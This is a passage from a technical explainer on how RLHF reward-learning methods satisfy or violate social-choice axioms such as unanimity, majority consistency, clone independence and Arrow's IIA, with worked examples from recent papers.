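But a reward model uses the same $\theta$ for all prompts, and a linear model's loss depends only on the difference between the two points in each comparison. The 15 comparisons in the example could therefore come from 15 different prompts with two responses each, and the best $\theta$ wouldn't change as long as the differences were the same. Annotators would all agree about one prompt, but their disagreements about the other 14 would lead the model to rank that prompt's responses the opposite way. With many thousands of comparisons and far fewer features, some interference of this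 kind is hard to avoid, though it needn't be strong enough to overturn a consensus.

The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it doesn't cover models that learn their features along with the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove similar failures for polynomial rewards and small neural networks, so linearity isn't the only cause.

Ge and colleagues conclude that prevailing RLHF practice is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint", but stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. The example with three annotators supports a more specific criticism, that minimising the loss can produce a linear reward that violates the consensus even when another linear reward respects it and has only slightly higher loss.

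## Whether richer models, better data or another rule restores unanimity

In the six-response example, the linear reward with the lowest loss ranked $c$ above $c'$ even though every annotator preferred $c'$. A developer could try to prevent this with a more flexible reward model, a different fitting rule, or a different set of comparisons. Each fix either fails on some profile or depends on a condition the developer may be unable to meet.

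### More flexible rewards

Bradley-Terry (BT) learning respects unanimity when every response can receive any score, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that raising the degree of a polynomial reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. For every degree $k$, there is an example with three annotators and two-feature responses in which the best polynomial of degree at most $k$ violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). The theorem covers the BT loss and any other loss that is strictly convex, has a lower bound and slopes upwards at zero.

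In their construction, two annotators always prefer the response with more of the first feature, and one always prefers the response with more of the second. We can think of the features as helpfulness and harmlessness. Response $c_1$ sits at $(0,0)$ and $c_0$ at $(\delta,\delta)$, so $c_0$ is slightly better on both features and all three annotators prefer it. Each of the other $k(k+1)$ responses has more of the first feature and less of the second than the one before it. The annotators therefore split two to one on every pair except $c_0$ and $c_1$. The proof has three steps:

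1. Put $c_0$ and $c_1$ at the same point, and find the scores that minimise the loss if the other responses can receive any score. There is exactly one solution with $c_1$ at zero.
2. Position the other responses so that the simple reward $-x-y$ produces exactly these scores, with $k+1$ responses on each of $k$ parallel lines. Along each line, the second feature falls twice as fast as the first rises, so a reward that penalises both features still increases. No other polynomial of degree $k$ produces the same scores. The difference between two such polynomials would be zero at $k+1$ points on every line, hence on all $k$ lines, and also at the origin, and only the zero polynomial has that property.
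3. Move $c_0$ back to $(\delta,\delta)$. By the same continuity argument as in the linear case, the best polynomial stays close to $-x-y$ when $\delta$ is small, and $-x-y$ gives $c_0$ a reward of $-2\delta$, below $c_1$'s zero.

Near these two responses, the fitted reward falls as either feature rises, although no annotator wants less of either. The reward fits the data well because one feature nearly always falls there when the other rises.

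The construction needs 4 responses for linear rewards, 8 for quadratics and 112 for polynomials of degree 10. This growth matters because the theorem applies when the degree is fixed before the responses are chosen. If the responses are fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each of them its own score, and BT learning with complete comparisons then respects unanimity among them. But such a polynomial could take almost any value between those responses, so its scores for new ones would be unreliable.

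Hollender and Kraiczy extend the unanimity result to small neural networks with one hidden layer of $w$ ReLU units. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line in the plane and rises linearly on the other, and the reward is a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant. For every width $w \ge 2$, the theorem gives a finite bound on the network's parameters under which the best network can still violate unanimity. The proof places so many responses in each part of the plane that, near the unanimous pair, any optimal network must have the same slope as a chosen network. That slope gives a higher reward to the response everyone ranks lower. The theorem is stated only for unanimity, but the larger camp's ranking is also the majority ranking in this example, so the network violates PMC too.

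The bound on the parameters guarantees that a best network exists and that it changes little when one response moves slightly. Without the bound, a network could use ever larger weights to separate two nearly identical responses. The theorem doesn't cover that case or deeper networks. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures occur, with suitable bounds, in networks of any fixed depth and width on top of fixed features, and in transformers of fixed architecture.

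Even if the conjecture is true, it may reveal little about large reward models. The construction uses 27 responses for a network of width 2, which has 9 parameters, and 1,683 responses for a network of width 10, which has 41. By contrast, a reward model built from a large language model usually has billions of parameters and far fewer labelled comparisons, so it may fit every training comparison separately. The theorems also describe the exact minimum of the loss, which training a large network may not reach. They rule out the general claim that flexibility guarantees unanimity, but they don't establish that large reward models violate unanimity.

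### Training on majority verdicts

Ge and colleagues kept the linear reward but replaced individual labels with the majority's preference on each pair. If the majority prefers $y$ to $z$, the pair adds a single term, $\ell(r_\theta(z)-r_\theta(y))$, to the loss. With the BT loss, this method is Xiao and colleagues' Copeland RLHF restricted to linear rewards.

This rule satisfies PMC for any nondecreasing loss that can fall below its value at zero. Suppose some $\theta$ produces the majority ranking. Multiplying $\theta$ by a large number widens every gap in the majority's direction, so each term approaches the lowest value the loss can take. Any other ranking contradicts the majority on at least one pair, and the term for that pair stays at $\ell(0)$ or above, so minimizing the loss selects the majority ranking. The argument fails for individual labels because disputed pairs limit how far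 the gaps can widen.

The rule still violates unanimity, and so does every other linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest (a C1 rule). Ge and colleagues prove this by constructing profiles with the same majority winners but different unanimous preferences. Such a rule must return the same ranking for all of these profiles, and no ranking it can return respects unanimity in every one.

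Their example has nine responses, each described by four features. Response $P_i$ has the value 1 on feature $i$ and 0 elsewhere, $N_i$ has $-1$ on feature $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $S$ has $\tfrac15$ on all four. No linear reward can rank $S$ first, because if $M$ is the largest absolute value among the reward's four parameters, $S$ receives at most $\tfrac45 M$, while one of the $P$ or $N$ responses receives exactly $M$.

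Each of the five annotators ranks one $P$ response first, $S$ second, then the other three $P$ responses, and then the $N$ responses in reverse order. The table gives each annotator's order of the $P$ responses in four profiles, where 2134 stands for $P_2, P_1, P_3, P_4$.

| Profile | The five annotators' orders of the $P$ responses | Never ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 | $P_1$ |
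| II | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 | $P_2$ |
| III | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 | $P_3$ |
| IV | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 | $P_4$ |

Each majority contest between two responses has the same winner in all four profiles. $S$ beats every other response, because no $P$ response comes first for more than two of the five annotators. Every $P$ response beats every $N$ response. Among the $P$ responses, $P_1$ beats $P_2$ and $P_3$, $P_2$ beats $P_3$ and $P_4$, $P_3$ beats $P_4$, and $P_4$ beats $P_1$.

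A C1 rule therefore returns the same ranking for all four profiles. Since $S$ can't come first, some other response must rank above it. If that response is $P_1$, the rule violates unanimity in profile I, where every annotator prefers $S$ to $P_1$. Profiles II to IV rule out $P_2$, $P_3$ and $P_4$ in the same way. Ranking any of the $N$ responses above $S$ also violates unanimity, because every annotator in every profile prefers $S$ to all of them.

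The example needs four $P$ responses. If there were only three and one was never ranked first, the other two would share the five first places, and one of them would beat $S$.

The conflict arises only because the reward must be linear. Without that restriction, the Copeland rule would rank $S$ first. A developer who fits a linear reward needs to know which preferences are unanimous. If the developer keeps only the majority verdicts and discards the individual labels, no later change to the loss can guarantee unanimity.

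### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that uses this extra information. They call it leximax Copeland subject to PO, where PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity. It works as follows:

1. List every pair on which all annotators agree, and find each response's Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.
2. To fill first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score. For each one, check whether some linear reward ranks it first and also respects every unanimous preference. The first response that passes takes the place.
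3. Fill second place in the same way, now also requiring the reward to keep the first response where it is. Continue until every place is full.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for a vector $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\langle\theta,\,x_y-x_z\rangle\ge 1 \quad\text{for every pair in which } y \text{ must rank above } z.$$

Requiring every reward gap to be at least 1 excludes ties without ruling out any ranking, because a reward that produces the right order with smaller gaps can be scaled up until it meets the requirement. A set of $m$ responses needs at most $m(m+1)/2$ checks, which is 21 for six responses and about 500,000 for a thousand.

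In profile I above, $S$ has the highest Copeland score but fails the check for first place. $P_1$ and $P_2$ tie for second-highest, with six wins each, but $P_1$ must rank below $S$, so the rule puts $P_2$ first and $S$ second. In profile II, $P_2$ must rank below $S$, so the rule puts $P_1$ first and $S$ second. The outputs differ even though the majority verdicts are identical, which is impossible for a C1 rule.

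The rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Unanimity** holds because every check includes the unanimous preferences.
- **PMC** holds because a majority ranking is also the order of the Copeland scores and never contradicts a unanimous preference. If a linear reward can produce that ranking, it passes every check.
- **Majority consistency** holds because a response that most annotators rank first wins all its contests. It also passes the first check, since the ranking of any annotator who puts it first respects all the unanimous preferences.
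- **Winner monotonicity** requires that moving the top response up in someone's ranking never costs it first place. Such a move can't improve any rival's Copeland score relative to the winner's, and the only new unanimous preferences it can create are in the winner's favour.

The rule doesn't guarantee first place to every Condorcet winner. $S$ beats all eight other responses, and no linear rule could put it first.

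Ge and colleagues assume that a linear reward can produce each annotator's ranking. Any annotator's ranking respects all the unanimous preferences, so the assumption ensures that a linear reward can produce at least one ranking that does. If the assumption fails, the rule may return nothing. In the earlier example of three responses on a line, this happens if every annotator ranks the middle one first, because no linear reward can rank it first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* objects that a developer can't test the assumption without collecting complete rankings. That paper avoids the assumption by adding a small correction to each response's linear reward, but the corrections don't carry over to new responses.

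The calculation doesn't need complete rankings, only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. But unanimity is hard to estimate. If 40 annotators all prefer $y$ to $z$ but each mislabels the pair 2% of the time, all 40 labels agree only 45% of the time. A single wrong label makes the rule treat the pair as disputed, which removes the protection. A sample can also make a pair look unanimous when it isn't. If 10% of a large population disagrees, five randomly chosen annotators will all agree 59% of the time.

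The rule also determines only a ranking, whereas the later stage of training depends on the gaps between rewards. In the earlier six-response example, it returns the majority ranking $a, a', b, b', c', c$. The smallest parameter vector that satisfies the linear program's conditions is $(10, 40)$, which gives rewards of 60, 59, 50, 49, 1 and 0. With a uniform base policy and $\beta = 1$, the closed-form policy would choose $a$ 73% of the time and $a'$ nearly all the rest. With the BT fit, it would choose $a$ only 25% of the time. Dividing the whole vector by 10 or 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but produce a very different policy, and the rule does not specify which size to use.

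Finally, the rule violates separability, so batches of feedback don't always combine consistently. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven responses in which the rule ranks $a$ first and $b$ second in each of two batches, but ranks $b$ first when the batches are combined. In the first batch, $b$ beats $a$ by four votes to one but loses to two other responses by three votes to two. The Copeland score counts these narrow defeats as full losses. In the combined data, $b$ wins all six of its contests. A developer who collects feedback in rounds could therefore see the top response change even though the same response came first in every round.

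### Minimising disagreements

Another natural rule for a linear model is the linear Kemeny rule. It adapts the Kemeny voting rule, which selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, by allowing only rankings that a linear reward can produce. Ge and colleagues prove that it satisfies PMC and separability. Separability holds because disagreements add up across batches, so a ranking that minimises them in each batch also minimises the total.

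The original Kemeny rule respects unanimity, but the linear version doesn't. Ge and colleagues give a counterexample with 20 responses, seven features and six annotators, and assert the final step without showing the count. It is short enough to do here. In their example, the order of responses 1 and 2 depends only on whether $\theta_1>\theta_2$, and all six annotators have $\theta_1>\theta_2$. Each of six further groups contains three responses whose order depends on one of the inequalities

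$$\theta_2>\theta_3,\quad \theta_3>\theta_4,\quad \dots,\quad \theta_6>\theta_7,\quad \theta_7>\theta_1.$$

For each of these seven inequalities, five annotators satisfy it and one reverses it, a different person each time. The inequalities form a cycle, so any reward must violate at least one.

If the rule keeps the six majority inequalities and violates the unanimous one, one annotator dissents on each of 18 pairs and all six dissent on responses 1 and 2, for a total of 24 disagreements. If it respects the unanimous preference, it must reverse at least one majority inequality, which covers three pairs. Five annotators then dissent on each of those three pairs and one dissents on each of the other 15, for a total of at least 30. Minimizing disagreements therefore means overruling all six annotators on responses 1 and 2.

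As in BT learning, a unanimous preference on one pair loses to weaker preferences on several. The Kemeny rule counts each disagreement equally, whatever the size of the reward gap, and its loss isn't convex, so the failure requires neither large gaps nor convexity.

A developer could require the linear Kemeny rule to respect every unanimous preference, as with Copeland. This restores unanimity, but Ge and colleagues show that the rule then no longer satisfies separability. For example, the rule must respect a batch's unanimous preference between responses 1 and 2, but if that batch is combined with another in which one annotator disagrees, the requirement no longer applies and the rule can reverse the pair.

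### Balancing the comparisons

Most developers would prefer to keep minimising a loss because their training software already does so. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore ask which comparisons would make loss minimisation respect unanimity for linear rewards. The direction of the difference $x_y - x_z$ determines which annotators prefer $y$ to $z$, while its length only affects how much the comparison contributes to the loss.

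They test the unanimity axiom in every direction, not just those in the data. When the annotators agree on at least one direction, the axiom holds exactly when $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the annotators' vectors, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

The six-response example violates this condition. The two camps have the vectors $(1,3)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the BT fit is about $(0.42, 0.09)$. Writing the fit as a combination of the two requires a weight of 0.03 on the larger camp and $-0.39$ on the smaller camp, so the fitted reward in effect counts the smaller camp's preferences against that camp.

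The positive result assumes idealised data, in which comparisons all have length one and cover every direction uniformly. Under these conditions, any convex, nondecreasing loss that has a lower bound and slopes upwards at zero satisfies unanimity in every direction if at least two annotators have different vectors.

The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data, the loss from one annotator depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that annotator's vector. For a fixed length, a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose $\theta$ fails to increase in a direction $x$ that everyone prefers. Then we can turn $\theta$ towards $x$, keeping its length the same, so that its angle to every annotator's vector shrinks. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original $\theta$ wasn't the best fit.

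The result depends on equal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case where directions are uniform but the lengths trace an ellipse slightly taller than it is wide. Two groups of nearly equal size have almost opposite preferences, and the BT fit contradicts both groups in a direction on which they agree. Lengths may vary, however, if their distribution is bounded and the same for every direction and every annotator.

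Summaries of the work can easily omit this condition. The abstract of Hollender and Kraiczy's earlier version, submitted to ICLR 2026, states that uniform coverage of the embedding space exactly recovers the axiomatic guarantees. The November 2026 version adds the counterexample and limits the positive result to unanimity with equal lengths. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, describes the result as requiring only uniform directions.

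PMC can fail even with idealised data. Suppose 51% of annotators have the vector $(1,0)$ and 49% have $(0,1)$. When PMC applies in every direction, it requires the learned reward to match the larger camp's vector and ignore the smaller camp. The best fit would weight both features equally if the camps were equal in size, and a small change in their sizes moves it only slightly, so at 51% the weights are still nearly equal and violate PMC. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether PMC is desirable here, since the required reward would jump from one camp's vector to the other's as the split crossed 50%. A compromise seems more reasonable when the camps are this close in size, so this failure is a weak argument against balanced data.

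### What balanced data would require

Of the two conditions, equal length is easier to meet. A developer with fixed features can divide each difference vector by its length before computing the loss, which leaves the annotators' preferences unchanged. In the six-response example, this moves the BT fit from $(0.42, 0.09)$ to about $(0.27, 1.14)$. The model then gives $c'$ a reward 0.03 higher than $c$, in agreement with every annotator. The fit is now a combination of the two camps' vectors with positive weights, 0.38 for the larger camp and 0.11 for the smaller. The directions in the example are still far from uniform, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this outcome, and the adjustment could fail on other data.

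Uniform directions are much harder to achieve. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest first using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to see whether a few directions dominate. The developer can then give more weight to comparisons in rare directions or, if there are too few, collect more. But annotators compare texts, and there may be no sensible pair of responses whose vectors differ in a particular direction. A representation with hundreds of features also has far more directions than any dataset can cover evenly. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

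It is also unclear what "uniform" should mean. Doubling the numerical scale of one feature doesn't change which rankings a linear reward can produce, because the model can halve the corresponding parameter. But it stretches the difference vectors, so comparisons that were uniform before no longer are. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the embedding space offers any meaningful standard for balance. They also ask when a developer should rebalance the data, and when the guarantee should instead reflect the comparisons that arise when the model is used.

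## Testing whether near-duplicate answers change the outcome

The balance of comparisons also matters when every response can receive any reward. Bradley-Terry (BT) learning ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against the others in the comparisons, so adding one response can reorder the rest. In the running example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the developer compares only A and B, A's fitted reward is higher than B's by $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. If the developer adds C to the comparisons, B's reward is higher than A's by about 0.31, even though each annotator's preference between A and B is unchanged.

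B and C are next to each other on all five ballots, so they are clones in the voting-theory sense. For example, C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. B beats C every time because all five annotators prefer the version without the mistake. A beats C only 60% of the time, because the two annotators who prefer B to A also prefer C to A.

Adding copies of an answer can lower its rank. Suppose the developer keeps A, B and C and adds paraphrases of B that annotators like exactly as much as B. B ranks above A only while C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Adding three paraphrases of B reduces C's share below a fifth and puts A back in first place. Adding three paraphrases of A instead would have the same effect.

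Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles, so the same answer appears in many wordings. How many of these versions reach the annotators depends on sampling and filtering as much as on people's preferences. A developer can merge exact copies, but paraphrases, reordered explanations and longer versions are harder to detect.

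Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that prompts can be unbalanced too. Anthropic, for example, let crowdworkers talk to its models about any topic they liked. If the training method is sensitive to near-copies, a developer has to check every addition to the dataset against the existing data, and anyone who can insert responses can manipulate the rewards.

### Copies and other added responses

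Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), applied to added options, requires that adding any third answer C leave the order of A and B unchanged. Clone independence requires this only when C is a copy of A or B. A rule can therefore satisfy clone independence and still change the order of A and B when C is a different answer.

Clone independence is easier to defend than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Adding a different answer can provide information about A and B, such as how far apart people place them, but adding a copy provides almost none. Clone independence is also easier to achieve, because some voting rules satisfy it, whereas Arrow's theorem shows that no reasonable ranking rule satisfies IIA.

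Luce's condition, which shares the name IIA, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate it with a system that guesses someone's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so people offered "dog" and "cat" divide evenly. If the system also offers "feline", the cat lovers split between the two synonyms, and the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. This violates Luce's condition because the odds of "dog" over "cat" have changed from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that gives all three words equal rewards predicts a third each, so adding a synonym for "cat" wrongly lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

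This problem differs from a voting rule violating an axiom. In the running example, BT learning breaks the axiom even if the developer knows every annotator's ranking exactly, and the remedy is a different aggregation rule. In the pet example, the choice model satisfies independence but people's choices don't, so the developer misreads the choices. A better choice model or a different question for the annotators could fix that. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that this double meaning of IIA explains why some researchers say RLHF satisfies it while others say it doesn't.

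### When annotators choose from a list

Xu and colleagues find that standard reward learning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) handle near-duplicates well when annotators compare two responses, but can fail when annotators pick a favourite from three or more. Suppose 60% of annotators favour one answer and 40% favour another, and the list contains two wordings of the popular answer and one of the other. If the popular answer's supporters split evenly, each of its wordings gets 30% of the choices, while the less popular answer gets 40%. The version of BT for longer lists makes the chance of choosing a response proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, so the less popular answer's reward is higher by $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29. Picking one favourite from a list is a plurality vote, and the popular answer loses because its votes are split, as the Chinese restaurant did in Conitzer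 and colleagues' example.

The paper derives the general condition for two kinds of response, where annotators care only about the kind. If each list contains $n$ responses from the base policy, which produces the popular kind with probability $q$, the popular kind gets the lower reward when its share of supporters is below

$$F(q) = \frac{q-q^{n}}{1-q^{n}-(1-q)^{n}}.$$

This is the average share of popular responses in lists that contain both kinds. For pairs, it is always one half, so the majority's choice wins. With $q = 0.8$, it is 60% for lists of three and 66% for lists of four, and it approaches 80% as lists grow longer. In lists of three or more, the more often the base policy already gives the popular answer, the more support that answer needs to win.

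In simulations with 60% support and $q = 0.8$, both methods learned to almost always give the popular kind of answer when trained on pairs and the unpopular kind when trained on longer lists. The results are this extreme partly because Xu and colleagues increase the weight on the reward as the dataset grows. With a fixed $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.29 would raise the odds of the unpopular answer by only a third.

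Another experiment tested reward models on a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer it briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, and was instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the list of responses had one from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

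Xu and colleagues trained reward models from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using either 800 pairs of responses or 800 lists of four. The models trained on pairs almost always gave the GPT-4 response the higher score, and they predicted about 70% of choices on 1,000 new pairs. Those trained on lists of four usually scored the GPT-3.5 response higher, and their accuracy fell below 50%. As before, three GPT-4 responses share 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts, but they used simulated annotators and built in the three-to-one imbalance.

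Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from a list into pairwise comparisons, which they think could be more robust. Whether this helps depends on what the annotators report. If the developer records only that the chosen response beat each of the others, the unpopular answer in the list of three still beats each popular wording by 40 to 30, and the fitted gap is again 0.29. If annotators rank the whole list, 60% of them place each popular wording above the unpopular answer, and the problem disappears. Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline avoids this failure because its contractors ranked every response.

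Two other methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to reproduce the diversity of people's preferences, and it treats the log-probability that the policy gives a response as the response's reward. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also fits the policy's probabilities directly to the comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer an answer with 10 possible wordings to one with $m$ wordings. Inclusive learning makes each wording of the popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so, leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the base policy, the popular answer's total probability is

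$$\frac{15}{15+m}.$$

This is the intended 60% when $m = 10$, but only 13% when $m = 100$. Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers, because a thousand-word answer can be phrased in many more ways than a ten-word one. With pairwise comparisons, DPO avoids this failure because it compares each response's probability with its probability under the base policy, which already divides an answer's probability among its wordings.

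### Robustness to approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues' axiom requires that adding a near-copy of an answer barely change the rewards of the existing answers. This is stricter than clone independence in voting, which concerns only the winner. The axiom applies only to representative datasets, in which the recorded win rates equal the population's. When data are scarce, comparisons involving a near-copy also provide information about the original, so the rewards ought to change.

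Procaccia and colleagues prove that BT learning with a penalty on large rewards fails the axiom. Their population has three types of annotator, each of whom chooses according to a personal BT model:

| Type | Share | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | a, b, c |
| 2 | 30% | c, a, b |
| 3 | 30% | b, c, a |

Each type's favourite is worth $\log 100$, the second choice $\log 10$ and the third $0$. Across the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If each answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win, a has the highest Borda total, 1.59, ahead of b with 1.50 and c with 1.41. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, with 2.14 to a's 2.04, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it.

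Since the rewards follow the Borda order, b now has the highest reward. At least one reward must therefore have changed by more than some fixed amount, even though the distance between c and its copy is zero. This means no distance is small enough to satisfy the axiom. Without the penalty, a's fitted reward goes from about 0.12 above b's to about 0.10 below it.

The example needs a population that a single BT model can't describe. If the only responses are A and B, and A wins 60% of the time, adding an exact copy of B changes nothing in an unpenalised fit, because the old rewards still match every win rate when the copy gets the same reward as B.

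Merging exact copies before training would satisfy the version of the axiom for exact clones. It doesn't help with approximate clones, because near-duplicates stay in the data and have almost the same effect as exact copies.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

The repair that Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give near-copies less weight in the loss. Let $S$ be the space of all possible responses, represented as vectors. The weight $w(y)$ of a sampled response is the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is

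$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

Their example uses a unit square with responses at three of its corners, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at $(0.9, 1)$ reduces the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The remaining 0.42 is split between the original and its copy, with 0.395 going to the copy. This uneven split does little harm because a response's own weight cancels out of the equation that determines its reward.

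The weights replace the distribution $D$ from which the developer drew responses, so the fitted rewards follow a Borda score in which a region's influence depends on the space it occupies, not on how many responses were sampled from it. If the sampled responses are evenly spread, the weighted and ordinary methods give the same rewards. Procaccia and colleagues also interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of what the ordinary loss would be if annotators had compared every response in $S$, with each unseen response assigned the win rates of its nearest sampled neighbour.

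They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones under several conditions. Each annotator must choose according to a BT model, and the annotator's reward may change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two responses. The dataset must be representative and compare every pair, each response must be able to receive any reward, and $\lambda$ must be positive. A nearby copy then has almost the same win rates as the original and mostly shares its weight, so the loss hardly changes. Because the penalty gives the loss a single, well-defined minimum, that minimum moves only slightly. The bound on this movement is proportional to the square root of the distance between the copy and the original, and it loosens as $\lambda$ shrinks.

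Procaccia and colleagues tested the method in an experiment where some of these conditions fail. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and then play three types of annotator. Of the annotator population, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. The first dataset contained 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. The second, also of 1,000, included a fourth topic, "restaurants", to add near-copies of the food descriptions. The researchers turned each description into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, trained small neural networks to predict rewards from the vectors, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

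With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. This matches the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics were about the same in both datasets. This result is encouraging because the theorem requires enough comparisons of every pair, whereas almost every description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. But Procaccia and colleagues designed the topics and the population to produce the failure, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply into topics.

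### What counts as a near-copy

The weights depend on the distance measure the developer chooses. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" may have similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. If annotators' rewards differ greatly between such answers, the theorem's guarantee covers only distances too small to be useful. An embedding may also place two versions of the same answer far apart because one is much longer. Rescaling one coordinate of the vectors can also change which sampled response is nearest, the same difficulty Hollender and Kraiczy met in defining balanced comparisons.

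The developer must also decide what $S$ contains. For the main result, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the space of vectors and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that many points in the cube may not correspond to sensible answers. When they restricted $S$ to points with coordinates close to those of the sampled responses, romance still had the highest reward in both datasets. This one alternative result is reassuring, but the developer still has to choose $S$. A bizarre response far from all the others can get a large weight merely because the space around it is empty, and victories over it then count heavily.

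The running example shows another limit. Suppose the method treats B and C as neighbours, giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each. B still has a higher weighted score than A, 0.575 to 0.55, and leads it by about 0.11 in reward. The theorem doesn't apply because its assumptions imply that annotators choose between two very similar responses almost at random, and here everyone prefers B to C. Real annotators can be unanimous about a small difference such as a spelling mistake, so two responses can be clones on every ballot and nearly identical as text without meeting the theorem's conditions.

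### Maximal lotteries and their limits

Maximal lotteries, which Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) produces without a penalty, always choose A in the running example, with or without C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by removing green, the counterpart of C, from their experiment with favourite colours. With only red and blue, and blue ahead by three to two, both RLHF and the self-play method learned to answer blue almost every time. When green was added, RLHF switched to red, the counterpart of B, while the self-play method still answered blue.

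Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. The prompt listed the available colours, so it changed along with the data, but the switch under RLHF is what the Borda result predicts.

Green comes directly after red on every ballot, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment tests only the case of clones, though they present it as a test of IIA, which is broader. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, the maximal lottery between A and B alone always chooses A, but adding C, which isn't a clone of either, makes B the most likely choice. Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of IIA about how the group compares two lotteries, but that version doesn't keep the relative probabilities of A and B fixed when another option is added.

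The guarantee holds for exact clones because no voter ranks another option between them. Each clone therefore has the same majority margin against any outside option, and contests among the clones affect only how they divide their combined probability. Training on majority verdicts doesn't have this guarantee, although it also ranks A first in the running example. When three annotators produce a symmetric cycle, the Copeland rule gives A, B and C one win each. Adding a copy of C directly below C on every ballot gives B and C two wins each and leaves A with one.

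Maximal lotteries protect against exact clones but not approximate ones. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, so the maximal lottery always chooses A. The developer adds B′, a slight rewording of B. Ninety-eight annotators rank the two wordings next to each other and split evenly over which is better. The other two like the new wording just enough to rank the responses B′, A, B. B′ then beats both A and B by 51 to 49, and the maximal lottery switches from always choosing A to always choosing B′. BT rewards hardly change. A's lead over B falls from 0.040 to 0.027, and B′ scores 0.027 above A.

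Two people's reaction to a change of wording has reversed the answer that everyone receives, though a defender of majority rule could accept this because most annotators prefer B′ to A. The penalty used in practice softens the effect by keeping the policy near the base policy. With a uniform base policy and $\tau = 0.1$, A's probability is 52% before the developer adds B′ and 33% afterwards, with 36% for B′ and 31% for B. Nearly all of that fall occurs because the uniform base policy gives B′ a third of the probability. Even with the penalty, the result therefore depends on how many versions of an answer the developer counts as separate responses.

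## When no single reward can represent the population's preferences

Each violation so far belongs to a particular method or class of methods, but Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to every method that ranks responses. It shows that no such method can satisfy all the axioms at once, whatever its loss function and however flexible its reward model.

### What Arrow's theorem assumes

The theorem concerns rules that take a finite number of annotators' rankings of at least three responses and return one ranking for the group. It imposes unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the group's order of two responses depends only on how each annotator orders those two. It also imposes two further conditions:

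- **Unrestricted profiles:** the rule must work for every combination of rankings that the annotators could have.
- **A transitive ranking:** the output may contain ties, but if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C.

Only a dictatorship, in which one annotator's strict preferences always prevail, meets all four. A reward model's ranking is automatically transitive because numbers have an order. Bradley-Terry (BT) learning with free scores also respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate IIA. Any replacement that keeps those properties will violate it too.

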